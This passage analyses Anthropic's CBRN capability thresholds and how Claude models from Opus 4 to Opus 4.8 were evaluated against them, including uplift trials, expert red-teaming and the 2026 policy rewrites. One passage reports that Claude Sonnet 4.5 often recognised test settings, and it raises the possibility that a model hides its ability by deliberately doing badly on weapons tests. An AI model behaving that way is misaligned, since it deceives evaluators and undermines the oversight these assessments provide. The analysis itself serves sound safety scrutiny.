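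The other tests were less clear. Both models beat the expert average on the virology questions with images, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had too, so the test could no longer distinguish between the three models. On the 33 weapons questions, Claude Opus 4 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable, and its reported score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from 17 in February to 18 in May. Every model passed some parts of the DNA test, but none completed the whole task. Anthropic ran the laboratory questions without search or specialist software, so those scores may underestimate what a user with those tools could achieve.

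Together, these results show why Anthropic could no longer make a convincing case that Claude Opus 4 couldn't significantly help a novice build a weapon, though none of them shows that it could. Only the 33 questions and the DNA test were clearly reassuring, and Anthropic did not trust the grading of the questions.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below

Anthropic had three main reasons for keeping Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Its users gained much less in the planning trial, the specialists found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored lower than Claude Opus 4 on the virology tasks. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

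That description is too confident for the virology tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, and only a score below 50% could rule out ASL-3. Anthropic noted that these scores were below the level that would indicate ASL-3, but this was the wrong limit to use because the decision depended on ruling CBRN-3 out. Anthropic had said that scores between the two limits would require further evaluation. The planning trial and the specialists' report could count as that evaluation, and both favoured ASL-2.

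The trial's figure of 1.70 was weaker evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 than it appears, because Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the model that it thought was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change the decision. Critics doubted that the available evidence could rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, or for other companies' models of similar ability, given how well these models did against virology experts.

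Anthropic based much of its case for keeping Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on comparisons with other models. Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4 and only somewhat better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. This reasoning is sensible if the earlier decision was right, but any mistake in that decision carries over to Claude Sonnet 4. Keeping Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was defensible, but it required more judgement than Anthropic acknowledged in the activation report.

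### Later models

After May 2025, Anthropic had less reason to determine whether its strongest models had reached CBRN-3. Those models already had ASL-3 protections, and confirming that they had passed the threshold would not have required more. Anthropic released its later top models through February 2026 under ASL-3, including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Whether smaller models had reached CBRN-3 remained an open question, and Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2.

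Anthropic changed its testing accordingly. For Claude Opus 4.1, an updated version of Claude Opus 4, it put tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and listed the automated ASL-3 tests as additional. In a later system card, Anthropic included a trial with people and two rounds of expert red-teaming at the ASL-4 level, but no longer listed the planning trial or the specialists' ASL-3 review. Anthropic kept several automated tests from 2025, such as the long virology tasks.

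This was a sensible use of testing time, but it did not directly tell the public whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. When Anthropic looked back on the activation, it again said only that it could no longer confidently rule out its most advanced model helping people with basic STEM backgrounds.

### A laboratory trial with novices

All of this evidence came from written plans, conversations and computer tasks. Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how well such tests measure a model's ability to help amateurs develop bioweapons. Anthropic was also unsure about this. Most experts it surveyed thought tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through laboratory work, was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. Anthropic had funded longer studies of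 the question.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The uplift, the ratio of the first rate to the second, was about 0.8.

These percentages fit four successes among 77 people in one group and five among 76 in the other. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. A standard approximation, which is rough for numbers this small, gives a 95% range for the uplift of about 0.2 to 2.8 times, so the trial is compatible with models making novices anywhere from much less likely to nearly three times as likely to finish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people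 in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

The trial does give evidence against a very large effect. If models had made most novices competent in the laboratory, far more than four people would have finished. It also suggests that the quality of a written plan is a poor predictor of practical success. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores for plans by about 2.5, but the laboratory trial found no comparable gain. The two trials used different people, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't use the gain in plan scores to estimate the gain in the laboratory.

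CBRN-3 covers several things the trial did not measure. The attackers in Anthropic's definition have funding and up to a year, and they may work in groups. Help with planning or obtaining materials may also count under the appendix's wording. Completion rates cannot show whether people with models got further before they failed, which might matter to attackers with time to try again. The trial measured how typical volunteers perform, but the danger may come from the few who are unusually persistent or good at using AI.

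The result does not show that Anthropic was wrong to activate ASL-3 in May 2025. The company had claimed only that it could not rule out CBRN-3, and a trial that cannot exclude a 2.8-fold uplift would not have ruled it out either. The trial would still have been useful evidence for a return to ASL-2, because it tested the practical skills that written plans leave out. It was already becoming less useful for later decisions when Hong and colleagues published it. By February 2026, Anthropic had released several stronger models, and a laboratory trial of novices takes much longer to organise than a new set of automated tests.

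## May 2025 to February 2026: ruling out CBRN-4

Once Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections, CBRN-4 became the weapons threshold that could require Anthropic to strengthen them again. Anthropic had to rule out that each top model had reached CBRN-4, until it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

### The follow-up assessment

While Anthropic upgrades a model to ASL-3, version 2.2 of the policy requires it to add any thresholds for which ASL-3 would be insufficient, and then show that the model is "sufficiently far away" from them. To show this, Anthropic has to make the same four-part case as for CBRN-3.

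The first task required nothing new for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had already published CBRN-4 in March and saw no need for further thresholds. The policy is ambiguous about the second. Its summary allows Anthropic to release an ASL-3 model once it has "conducted" the assessment, but its deployment section requires Anthropic to have "confirmed" that the model is far enough from the next thresholds. Anthropic surely meant the stricter version, since an assessment that could not stop a release would have little purpose.

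Anthropic did not put a number on "sufficiently far". It aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A month is enough for automated tests and a few days of expert questioning, but not for a long experiment with teams of scientists.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test probably lacks the dangerous ability, while one that does well on a rule-in test probably has it. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people. None of the three tests Anthropic used for CBRN-4 in May 2025 compared people who had access to the model with people who did not.

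The first was a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote them as a safe but weak proxy for the creativity needed to design a new weapon. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08 out of 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. Anthropic had no pass mark, but it treated a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence that the new model was below CBRN-4.

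That comparison is reassuring only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far below the threshold. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 0.10, so the older model may already have scored about four times as high as experts would on these questions. Anthropic acknowledged that comparing each model with its predecessor could hide a gradual approach to a threshold, so it did not count the test as strong evidence.

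Claude Opus 4 scored 0.81 when Anthropic also took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average, because the answers are hard to check and it thought an attacker could not tell which were right. This is a reasonable assumption about novices, but CBRN-4 concerns state programs with expert teams. Those experts could discard the worst ideas and test others in a laboratory, so they might get more from the model than the average suggests. For one of its CBRN-3 virology tasks, Anthropic had reported the best of five attempts, which assumes that a novice can choose well. It is odd to assume that states are worse at choosing than novices, though answers to the virology task may have been easier to check.

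The second test had six computational biology tasks, which Anthropic developed with the company Faculty. The model could use specialist software and databases, and could earn partial credit. Outside partners helped set two threshold scores for each task, a lower one below which a model clearly could not do the task and an upper one above which it succeeded.

Claude Opus 4 was clearly below the lower limit on four of the six tasks. On the fifth, half the outputs from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were above it, and on the sixth a substantial number were. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes scored well by finding published answers or remembering them from training, which is little evidence that they can do new research. It concluded that both models were still a long way from speeding up this kind of work. Those answers may explain the high scores on the last two tasks, but Anthropic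 did not report how the models did without them, so the two tasks give little evidence either way.

For the third test, one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning several versions of the model without safeguards. Anthropic asked the expert to report on whether the model would meaningfully help experts develop new biological threats, but set no fixed threshold for the result. The expert found some uplift "in at least one place" but thought the model was unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree and was about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One person's judgement after two days is weak evidence of what a state program could do. Anthropic had put more effort into testing for CBRN-3, for which several Deloitte specialists questioned the models for three days.

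Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it could "confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities" and that Claude Opus 4 was still far from the threshold. In the same system card, it described its work on the ASL-4 threat models as preliminary. These statements are hard to reconcile, because version 2.2 requires a compelling case that Anthropic has identified the most likely and serious threats. A developer can be confident without a complete list of threats if its model does badly on every relevant task, but Claude Opus 4 did well on the creative questions and gave the expert some help.

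The American and British government institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, including for CBRN risks. Anthropic did not publish their findings in the system card, but it promised both institutes a lightly redacted copy of its own capability report.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the policy did not require new tests for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. The model had not improved enough over Claude Opus 4 to count as notably more capable, and six months had not passed. Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests, but there were no trials with people, expert red-teaming or new tests by government partners. It also gave low priority to saturated tests, on which models already score too high to be told apart.

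Skipping a full assessment for a small update is sensible, but a series of small updates will eventually require one, because Anthropic compares each model with the last one it fully assessed, not the last one it released. If three releases in a row each multiply effective compute by 1.8, they reach 1.8, 3.2 and 5.8 times the level of the assessed model. The third exceeds the fourfold limit and needs a full assessment, even though it has only 1.8 times the effective compute of the second.

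The test of creative biology lacked this protection. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.48, which Anthropic compared with 0.47 for Claude Opus 4, slightly higher than the 0.45 it had reported in May. Each model scored close to the one before, and even the total rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41 was within the margins of error, so the test could not show whether the models were improving slowly or not at all.

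Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly on two of the six computational tasks and again scored below the lower limit on four. Anthropic concluded that the model did not differ significantly from Claude Opus 4 on the CBRN-4 tests. Its case for Claude Opus 4.1 therefore depended heavily on the May assessment, including the work of that one expert. Anthropic also corrected an error in the May scores for two parts of the DNA test. It had used that test for CBRN-3, so the error did not directly affect the CBRN-4 finding.

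For its next major model, Anthropic again relied on automated tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the creative questions and the computational tasks among its biological tests, but no trial with people and no expert red-teaming.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, judged the model well below the ASL-4 thresholds. He was more concerned that it often recognised when it was being tested, which could make it seem better behaved than it was. He thought other evidence showed that this was not the main reason for its improved behaviour. In a weapons test, a model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly, a problem Anthropic had anticipated for ASL-4 tests in 2023. A low automated score is weaker evidence if a model might be hiding its ability.

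### Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, much more broadly. It kept the two automated tests, added others in bioinformatics and ran an uplift trial in virology at the ASL-4 level. It also arranged two rounds of expert red-teaming, one with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since May, the company had gone from mainly testing what a model could do alone to also measuring how much the model helped people.

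Anthropic also described the threshold differently. In *claude opus 4.5 system card*, the blogger dave-engineer (2025) reported that ASL-4 now partly meant raising a second-tier state bioweapons program to the first tier. He objected that a model could significantly help a state build advanced weapons and still be below ASL-4 if the state did not reach the first tier.

His objection is fair, and it applies equally to the policy's working definition, which requires entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class team. However, the new description is easier to satisfy in one respect, because a second-tier program starts closer to the top. Suppose experts give entry-level biologists 30 points out of 100, a second-tier program 65 and a first-tier program 90, and a model adds 25 points to both the biologists' score and the second-tier program's. The program reaches the first-tier score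 of 90, but the biologists reach only 55. The model would meet the new description and the policy's general definition, but not the policy's working definition.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed neither AI R&D-4 nor CBRN-4, but immediately qualified this, as dave-engineer pointed out. Even without the qualification, the conclusion is weaker than the one about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had described as far from the threshold. The policy requires a model to be sufficiently far from the threshold, so a model just below it may not meet the requirement.

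Critics of Anthropic's later assessments thought that the company relied mainly on a written uplift trial to rule out CBRN-4, with a result extremely close to the limit. In May 2025, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.53 times was too close to a limit of 2.8 to rule out CBRN-3. By the same reasoning, a result very close to the CBRN-4 limit should have kept Anthropic from ruling out CBRN-4, unless the limit was especially cautious or the other evidence was strong.

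A cautious answer would have been much more burdensome for Anthropic this time than in May, because it had no ASL-4 standard ready to activate. This difference does not show that the company judged the evidence unfairly.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The company again changed its tests, adding a trial that measured how much the model helped people with creative biology and testing virology protocols at the ASL-4 level. Version 2.2 was still in force, so Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 only if it had confirmed that the model was far enough from the CBRN-4 threshold.

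| Model | Tests bearing on CBRN-4 | Preset limit | Result or conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Creative biology questions | No clear limit; similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.41) | 0.45 |
| | Six computational tasks | A lower and an upper limit for each | Clearly below the lower limit on four |
| | One expert for two days | None | Unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree |
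| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | The same questions and tasks; no experts | The same limits for the tasks | 0.48; below the lower limit on four tasks; no significant change |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | The same kinds of automated test; no experts listed | Limits for the computational tasks | Well below ASL-4, in Mowshowitz's judgement |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Automated tests, a virology trial with people, experts and CAISI | A limit on uplift in the trial | Does not cross CBRN-4, with a qualification |
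| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | A creative biology trial with people and a virology protocol test, among others | Not a single limit | Released under ASL-3 |

### What would a decisive experiment look like?

To test whether a model meets the working definition, Anthropic could recruit 20 teams of five biologists with recent doctorates and give the model to half of the teams. Every team would spend a year on a difficult but harmless project that requires skills similar to those needed for a weapons program. Experts who did not know which teams had the model would grade the results against the work of a world-class team on the same project. If the teams with the model came close to the world-class team and the others did not, the model would probably have reached CBRN-4.

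Anthropic would have trouble finding the world-class team. It cannot hire a state's weapons scientists, and outsiders know little about their skill. The best civilian laboratories could take their place but may have different strengths. A harmless project might also leave out the hardest parts of a real weapons program.

Even 100 biologists would be too few for a confident answer. If all ten teams with the model fell short of the world-class level, the true chance of such a team reaching it could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all thirty out of thirty teams fell short, that upper limit would drop to about 10%. The experiment would also take too long. A one-year trial that began when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 would have finished after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

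Anthropic therefore has to use smaller tests, and these covered some parts of the definition more thoroughly than others. The table describes the tests of Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic explained its methods in detail.

| Part of CBRN-4 | Automated test | Expert judgement | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons design | Creative questions about harmless organisms | The expert discussed ideas and designs | Whether a new design would work |
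| Faster development | Computational tasks | The expert judged overall uplift | How much time a program would save |
| Lower technical barriers | Some of the skills in the computational tasks | The expert looked for bottlenecks | Whether a team that was stuck could continue |
| Entry-level team reaches world-class level | None | None directly | How a team performs with the model |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None by Anthropic | Government partners advised or tested | Partners' findings not public |

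The computational tasks came closest to testing acceleration, since Anthropic designed them to cover skills a model would need to speed up research on pathogens. But they measured the quality of the model's output, not the time it saved. A model could do mediocre work and still save experts months if they could correct it quickly, or do good work that saved little time because the task wasn't delaying them. The trials with people for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 partly addressed this by measuring the effect on users, but they tested individual parts of a weapons program rather than a whole one.

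Anthropic can defend the smaller tests by arguing that a model that fails at simple parts of a project could hardly help with all of it. That argument works well for novices, because one step they cannot do is enough to stop them, but less well for experts. If the model can help with only one step of a ten-step project, a novice will still fail at the other nine. But a state program whose scientists have been stuck on that step for years, and can already do the rest, may now succeed.

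This is what Anthropic means by a dramatic reduction in technical barriers, so a low average across many tasks cannot by itself rule out CBRN-4. Anthropic also has to show that the model gives no substantial help with the steps that hold state programs back. Outsiders may not know what those steps are, and people who know may not be free to say. That is a good reason to involve government specialists, such as those at CAISI, who may have access to secret information. For the same reason, the best evidence about CBRN-4 is unlikely to become public.

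Ho and Berg had already questioned whether such tests measure the real risk from novices. The problem is worse for CBRN-4, because researchers can test novices in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues later did, but can't run a similar trial with a state weapons program.

### Was ruling out CBRN-4 becoming harder?

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It said it had noted the same difficulty in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The statement does not show that Anthropic had the same doubts about CBRN-4.

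The evidence on AI R&D-4 was also subjective, since it came partly from asking Anthropic's own staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic considered the threshold ruled out if fewer than half said yes and they estimated a modest gain in productivity. Critics replied that if even a quarter said yes, there would be a substantial chance that the model had reached the threshold. For CBRN-4, Anthropic could not ask people who did the relevant job every day, so it relied on outside specialists and substitute tasks.

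Anthropic seems to have responded differently on autonomy and on CBRN weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz called the decision to keep that model at ASL-3 "non-trivial". By his account, Anthropic expected to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice, and was prioritizing preparations for ASL-4 on CBRN weapons. The CBRN preparations suggest the company thought it might soon be unable to rule out CBRN-4, although it is also prudent to prepare for a threshold that is still some way off.

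Mowshowitz was more critical three months later. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the release under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process for assessing catastrophic risks as a whole "is breaking down" and could not be trusted to reach the right answer for a future Claude Opus 5. The record on CBRN-4 partly supports him. Anthropic had improved its evidence by adding trials with human participants and red-teaming by government, but it was still choosing new tests from one model to the next, and its conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 included a separate discussion of "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Better tests of how much a model helps experts would need more time and people, while Anthropic was releasing a new top model about every three months.

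## 2026: CB-1 and CB-2 replace the two thresholds

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1, and CBRN-4 with a threshold for "novel" ones, now called CB-2. It also changed what Anthropic has to do when a model crosses a threshold.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

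When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Its main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

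Anthropic had intended the thresholds to make its teams finish important protections before a release, and it thought this had worked. For example, it had developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 deployment standard. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but an announcement that Anthropic cannot rule out a danger is much less persuasive than proof of one.

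The company also gave two reasons unrelated to testing. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were putting competitiveness and growth first, and the higher tiers of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and the report describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written ASL-4 requirements that were easy to meet, but thought that would undermine the purpose of the policy.

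Anthropic's account of ambiguity fits its test results, such as the planning trial in which Claude Opus 4 came close to the limit. But version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model with ambiguous results as though it had passed the threshold. Anthropic could do this for CBRN-3 because it had ASL-3 protections ready. Doing so for CBRN-4 would have been very difficult because ASL-4 did not exist. The difficulty of acting on unclear evidence probably explains the rewrite better than the unclear evidence alone.

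### From who gets help to what they make

The table compares the old and new wordings.

| Element | CBRN-3 | Non-novel weapons, version 3.0 | CBRN-4 | Novel weapons, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Basic technical backgrounds | The same | Moderately resourced state programs | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support |
| Help | Significant | Significant | Substantial | Significant |
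| Task | Create or obtain, and deploy (the appendix has "or" throughout) | Create or obtain, and deploy | Develop | Create or obtain, and deploy |
| Weapons | CBRN | Chemical and biological | CBRN (biological in the working definition) | Chemical and biological |
| Scale of harm | No minimum | Serious potential for catastrophe | No minimum | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | None | None of its own | None |

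CB-1 covers the same people as CBRN-3 and keeps the example of an undergraduate STEM degree. Anthropic removed the appendix that had defined CBRN-3 in more detail, which ended the conflict between "and" and "or". The stricter "and" remained, so a model that helps novices obtain a weapon but not deploy it may fall below the threshold. Removing the appendix also removed the 2023 baseline and the attackers' year of preparation. Without the baseline, each model could again be compared only with its predecessor.

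The new minimum scale of harm excludes crude devices that could kill only a few people, which the wording of CBRN-3 included. It's less clear how large an attack has to be. In 2023, Anthropic's example of a catastrophe was thousands of deaths. In version 3.0, it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. If "catastrophic damages" has the same meaning in the weapons threshold, a model that helped a novice kill 5,000 people might not reach that threshold.

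The higher threshold changed much more. It no longer specifies a state program and now covers any threat actor. This partly closes a gap in the March 2025 wording, which did not cover a trained biologist working alone because she was neither a novice nor a state. A model now reaches the higher threshold if it significantly helps her make and deploy a sufficiently destructive new weapon.

CBRN-4 gave three examples of how a model might help a state, including designing a novel weapon and speeding up a program so that it took five years instead of ten. Suppose a model speeds up a state's program to build a known chemical weapon by that much. The model would have reached CBRN-4 under the general definition, but this help meets neither new threshold, because the state's scientists are not novices and the weapon isn't novel. Anthropic would probably apply ASL-3 protections to such a model anyway,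 since it could most likely help novices too. But under the policy, a faster state program is no longer a separate reason for concern.

But Anthropic put the word "novel" only in the threshold's heading. The definition underneath separates the two thresholds by the amount of damage, so it would cover a known pathogen that could cause a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, even though that pathogen isn't novel. It would not cover a newly invented poison that could kill thousands, although the poison would fit the heading.

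### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Earlier in February, Anthropic had still reported conclusions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When it announced version 3.0, it did not explain why radiological and nuclear weapons no longer had a threshold. Dropping the threshold for these weapons brings the policy closer to Anthropic's practice, since the company had left testing for them to the US government.

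Another Anthropic threshold could in principle cover a model that transformed nuclear weapons research. It applies to AI systems that automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields that affect international security, and Anthropic listed weapons development as an example. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at weapons physics but ordinary at AI research. To reach the threshold, a model would also have to replace or greatly accelerate a large, top-tier team, which is much more than helping a state past one obstacle.

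### Where the names come from

The names CB-1 and CB-2 do not appear in version 3.0 or 3.4. They seem to have developed from Anthropic's risk reporting. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic called the non-novel threat "CB weapons threat model 1". *CB Threat Models*, an outsider's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, uses both short names, so they were apparently in use by 7 April, when Anthropic published the card.

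The numbers in CB-1 and CB-2 therefore refer to threat models, not to AI Safety Levels as the 3 in CBRN-3 did. A model that reaches CB-2 does not need "ASL-2" or any other tier numbered 2. Anthropic now uses the safety levels only to describe protections it already has. It stopped listing controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid.

### What crossing a threshold requires

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
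|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the lower threshold | ASL-3 protections before release | Anthropic maintains or improves its ASL-3 protections |
| A model reaches the higher threshold | ASL-4 protections expected, though Anthropic had not written them | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use |
| The evidence is unclear | Anthropic acts as though the model has reached the threshold | No fixed rule; Anthropic reports what it believes |
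| Protections are not ready | Interim measures, or withdrawal and a pause in training | Anthropic may pause, and would "strongly consider" it |

For a model that reaches CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying ways someone could carry out such an attack, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers.

Those plans fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make such an attack significantly more likely. Even attackers with plenty of money and staff should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic expects this to require security at about RAND's SL4, one level below the maximum. For CB-1, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its industry recommendations, though it cannot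 guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for CB-2.

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, when it has a clear lead and when all its serious competitors have strong safety measures. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could reach CB-2 without being highly capable. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor had introduced at a similar or lower cost, but it would not necessarily have to delay development.

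The same definition limits outside scrutiny. Anthropic is required to commission an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. But since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases.

Anthropic's main remaining obligation is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months stating whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold and whether its protections meet the industry recommendations. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

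One advantage of this arrangement is that Anthropic can be more honest about a model reaching CB-2 than about one reaching CBRN-4, because the admission has much milder consequences for the company. But the admission also achieves less, since it no longer forces Anthropic to build the protections it considers adequate.

### The May revision

Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the definition of CB-2. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons.

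Anthropic considers a model to have reached CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a new weapon from beginning to end. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of these specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a typical team as having millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. The weapon must have the potential to cause a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19.

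The threat model is a group that can buy equipment and hire good young scientists but cannot recruit the one person who knows how to do the hardest parts. This threat model resembles the working definition of CBRN-4, in which a model raised entry-level PhD biologists to the level of a world-class team. The revision also restored a 2023 baseline that version 3.0 lacked.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic described the change as a revision to "better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the change took effect, Anthropic instead called it a clarification of what the earlier threshold had meant, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic believed that its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

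Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that description in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calling the new definition "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and a further weakening of the policy. He had not noticed the revision until he read the system card, and thought Anthropic should have done more to announce it. He could see why someone might choose the new threshold, but thought it was too high.

He also doubted the threat model. A shortage of elite specialists is one barrier to a novel weapon, but he thought there were many others, and that a model could weaken those without replacing a specialist. In his view, a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. He was also not convinced that a model has to help with the whole project to be dangerous.

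### Is the new threshold harder to reach?

A hypothetical project with five difficult stages shows the difference between helping and substituting. A team of recent PhDs has a 50% chance of completing each stage, so it finishes the project in about 3% of attempts. With a model's help, the chance at each stage rises to 70% and the team finishes in about 17% of attempts, more than five times as often. With a world-leading specialist, the chance at each stage would be 90% and the team would finish in about 59% of attempts. The model helps the team significantly, as the old definition required, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist.

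The table compares the definitions in this and other invented cases. The weapons are all novel.

| What the model does | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the team's chance from 3% to 17%, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Not reached |
| Raises the chance from 3% to 59%, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Reached |
| Raises the chance from 3% to 59%, for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached |
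| Doubles the chance of success for a team that already has a world-leading specialist, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Reached | Not reached, because the team does not need a substitute |

Mowshowitz is therefore right about most cases but wrong that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. Anthropic lowered the required scale of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it, so a model could reach the new threshold without having reached the old one. This probably matters less in practice than requiring a model to replace a specialist rather than just help. A model that can replace a leading specialist for a COVID-scale weapon can probably at least help with something worse, and models are likely to become significantly helpful well before they can replace anyone.

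One argument for the higher bar is that nearly any capable model saves an expert team some time, so a threshold based on significant help to experts leaves a lot to the tester's judgement. The new wording at least suggests an experiment comparing a team that has the model with one that has a specialist. But testers would still have to decide how closely the results must match. If a team had a 45% chance of success with the model and 59% with a specialist, the definition would not settle whether the model had "functionally" replaced the specialist.

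Anthropic's claim that its old arguments still work is mostly sound, because a model that gives experts no significant help also cannot replace them. The claim is weaker for COVID-scale weapons, which the old threshold did not cover. The more important problem is that a model below the new threshold may have crossed the old one, and the policy does not require Anthropic to say so. Mowshowitz hoped the company would disclose such a case, but did not think Claude Opus 4.8 was one.

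### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8

*CB Threat Models* says that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic considered the remaining risk of a catastrophe "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Specialists who tested it on chemical weapons similarly reported that it was good at bringing together published research, which would save an attacker time, but that its reasoning sometimes contained errors and careless mistakes that would make a project fail.

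For Claude Opus 4.8, released the following month, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological risk. It argued that expert red-teaming and trials with people were unnecessary because the new model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview.

One of the CB-2 tests, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, required participants to analyse unfamiliar genetic sequences, predict how well others would perform and design better ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people with strong backgrounds in biology and machine learning. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of human scores at prediction but did not reach the 75th percentile at design. In another test, models predicted how changes to a virus shell used in medicine would affect its assembly. They did worse when they had access to a dataset about a different type of the virus, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that models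 still make poor strategic choices in open-ended research.

These tests are relevant to CB-2 but measure only a small part of it. Anthropic described both as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators. CB-2 is defined by what a team can achieve with the model over a whole project, and the results of a model working alone on a short design task are only indirect evidence of that.

*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* questions the decision to skip new evaluations. Relying on the results for Claude Mythos Preview makes sense only if Claude Opus 4.8 is no more capable in any relevant respect, but Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests. Anthropic had also just rewritten the CB-2 threshold, so the earlier finding applied to a different version of it.

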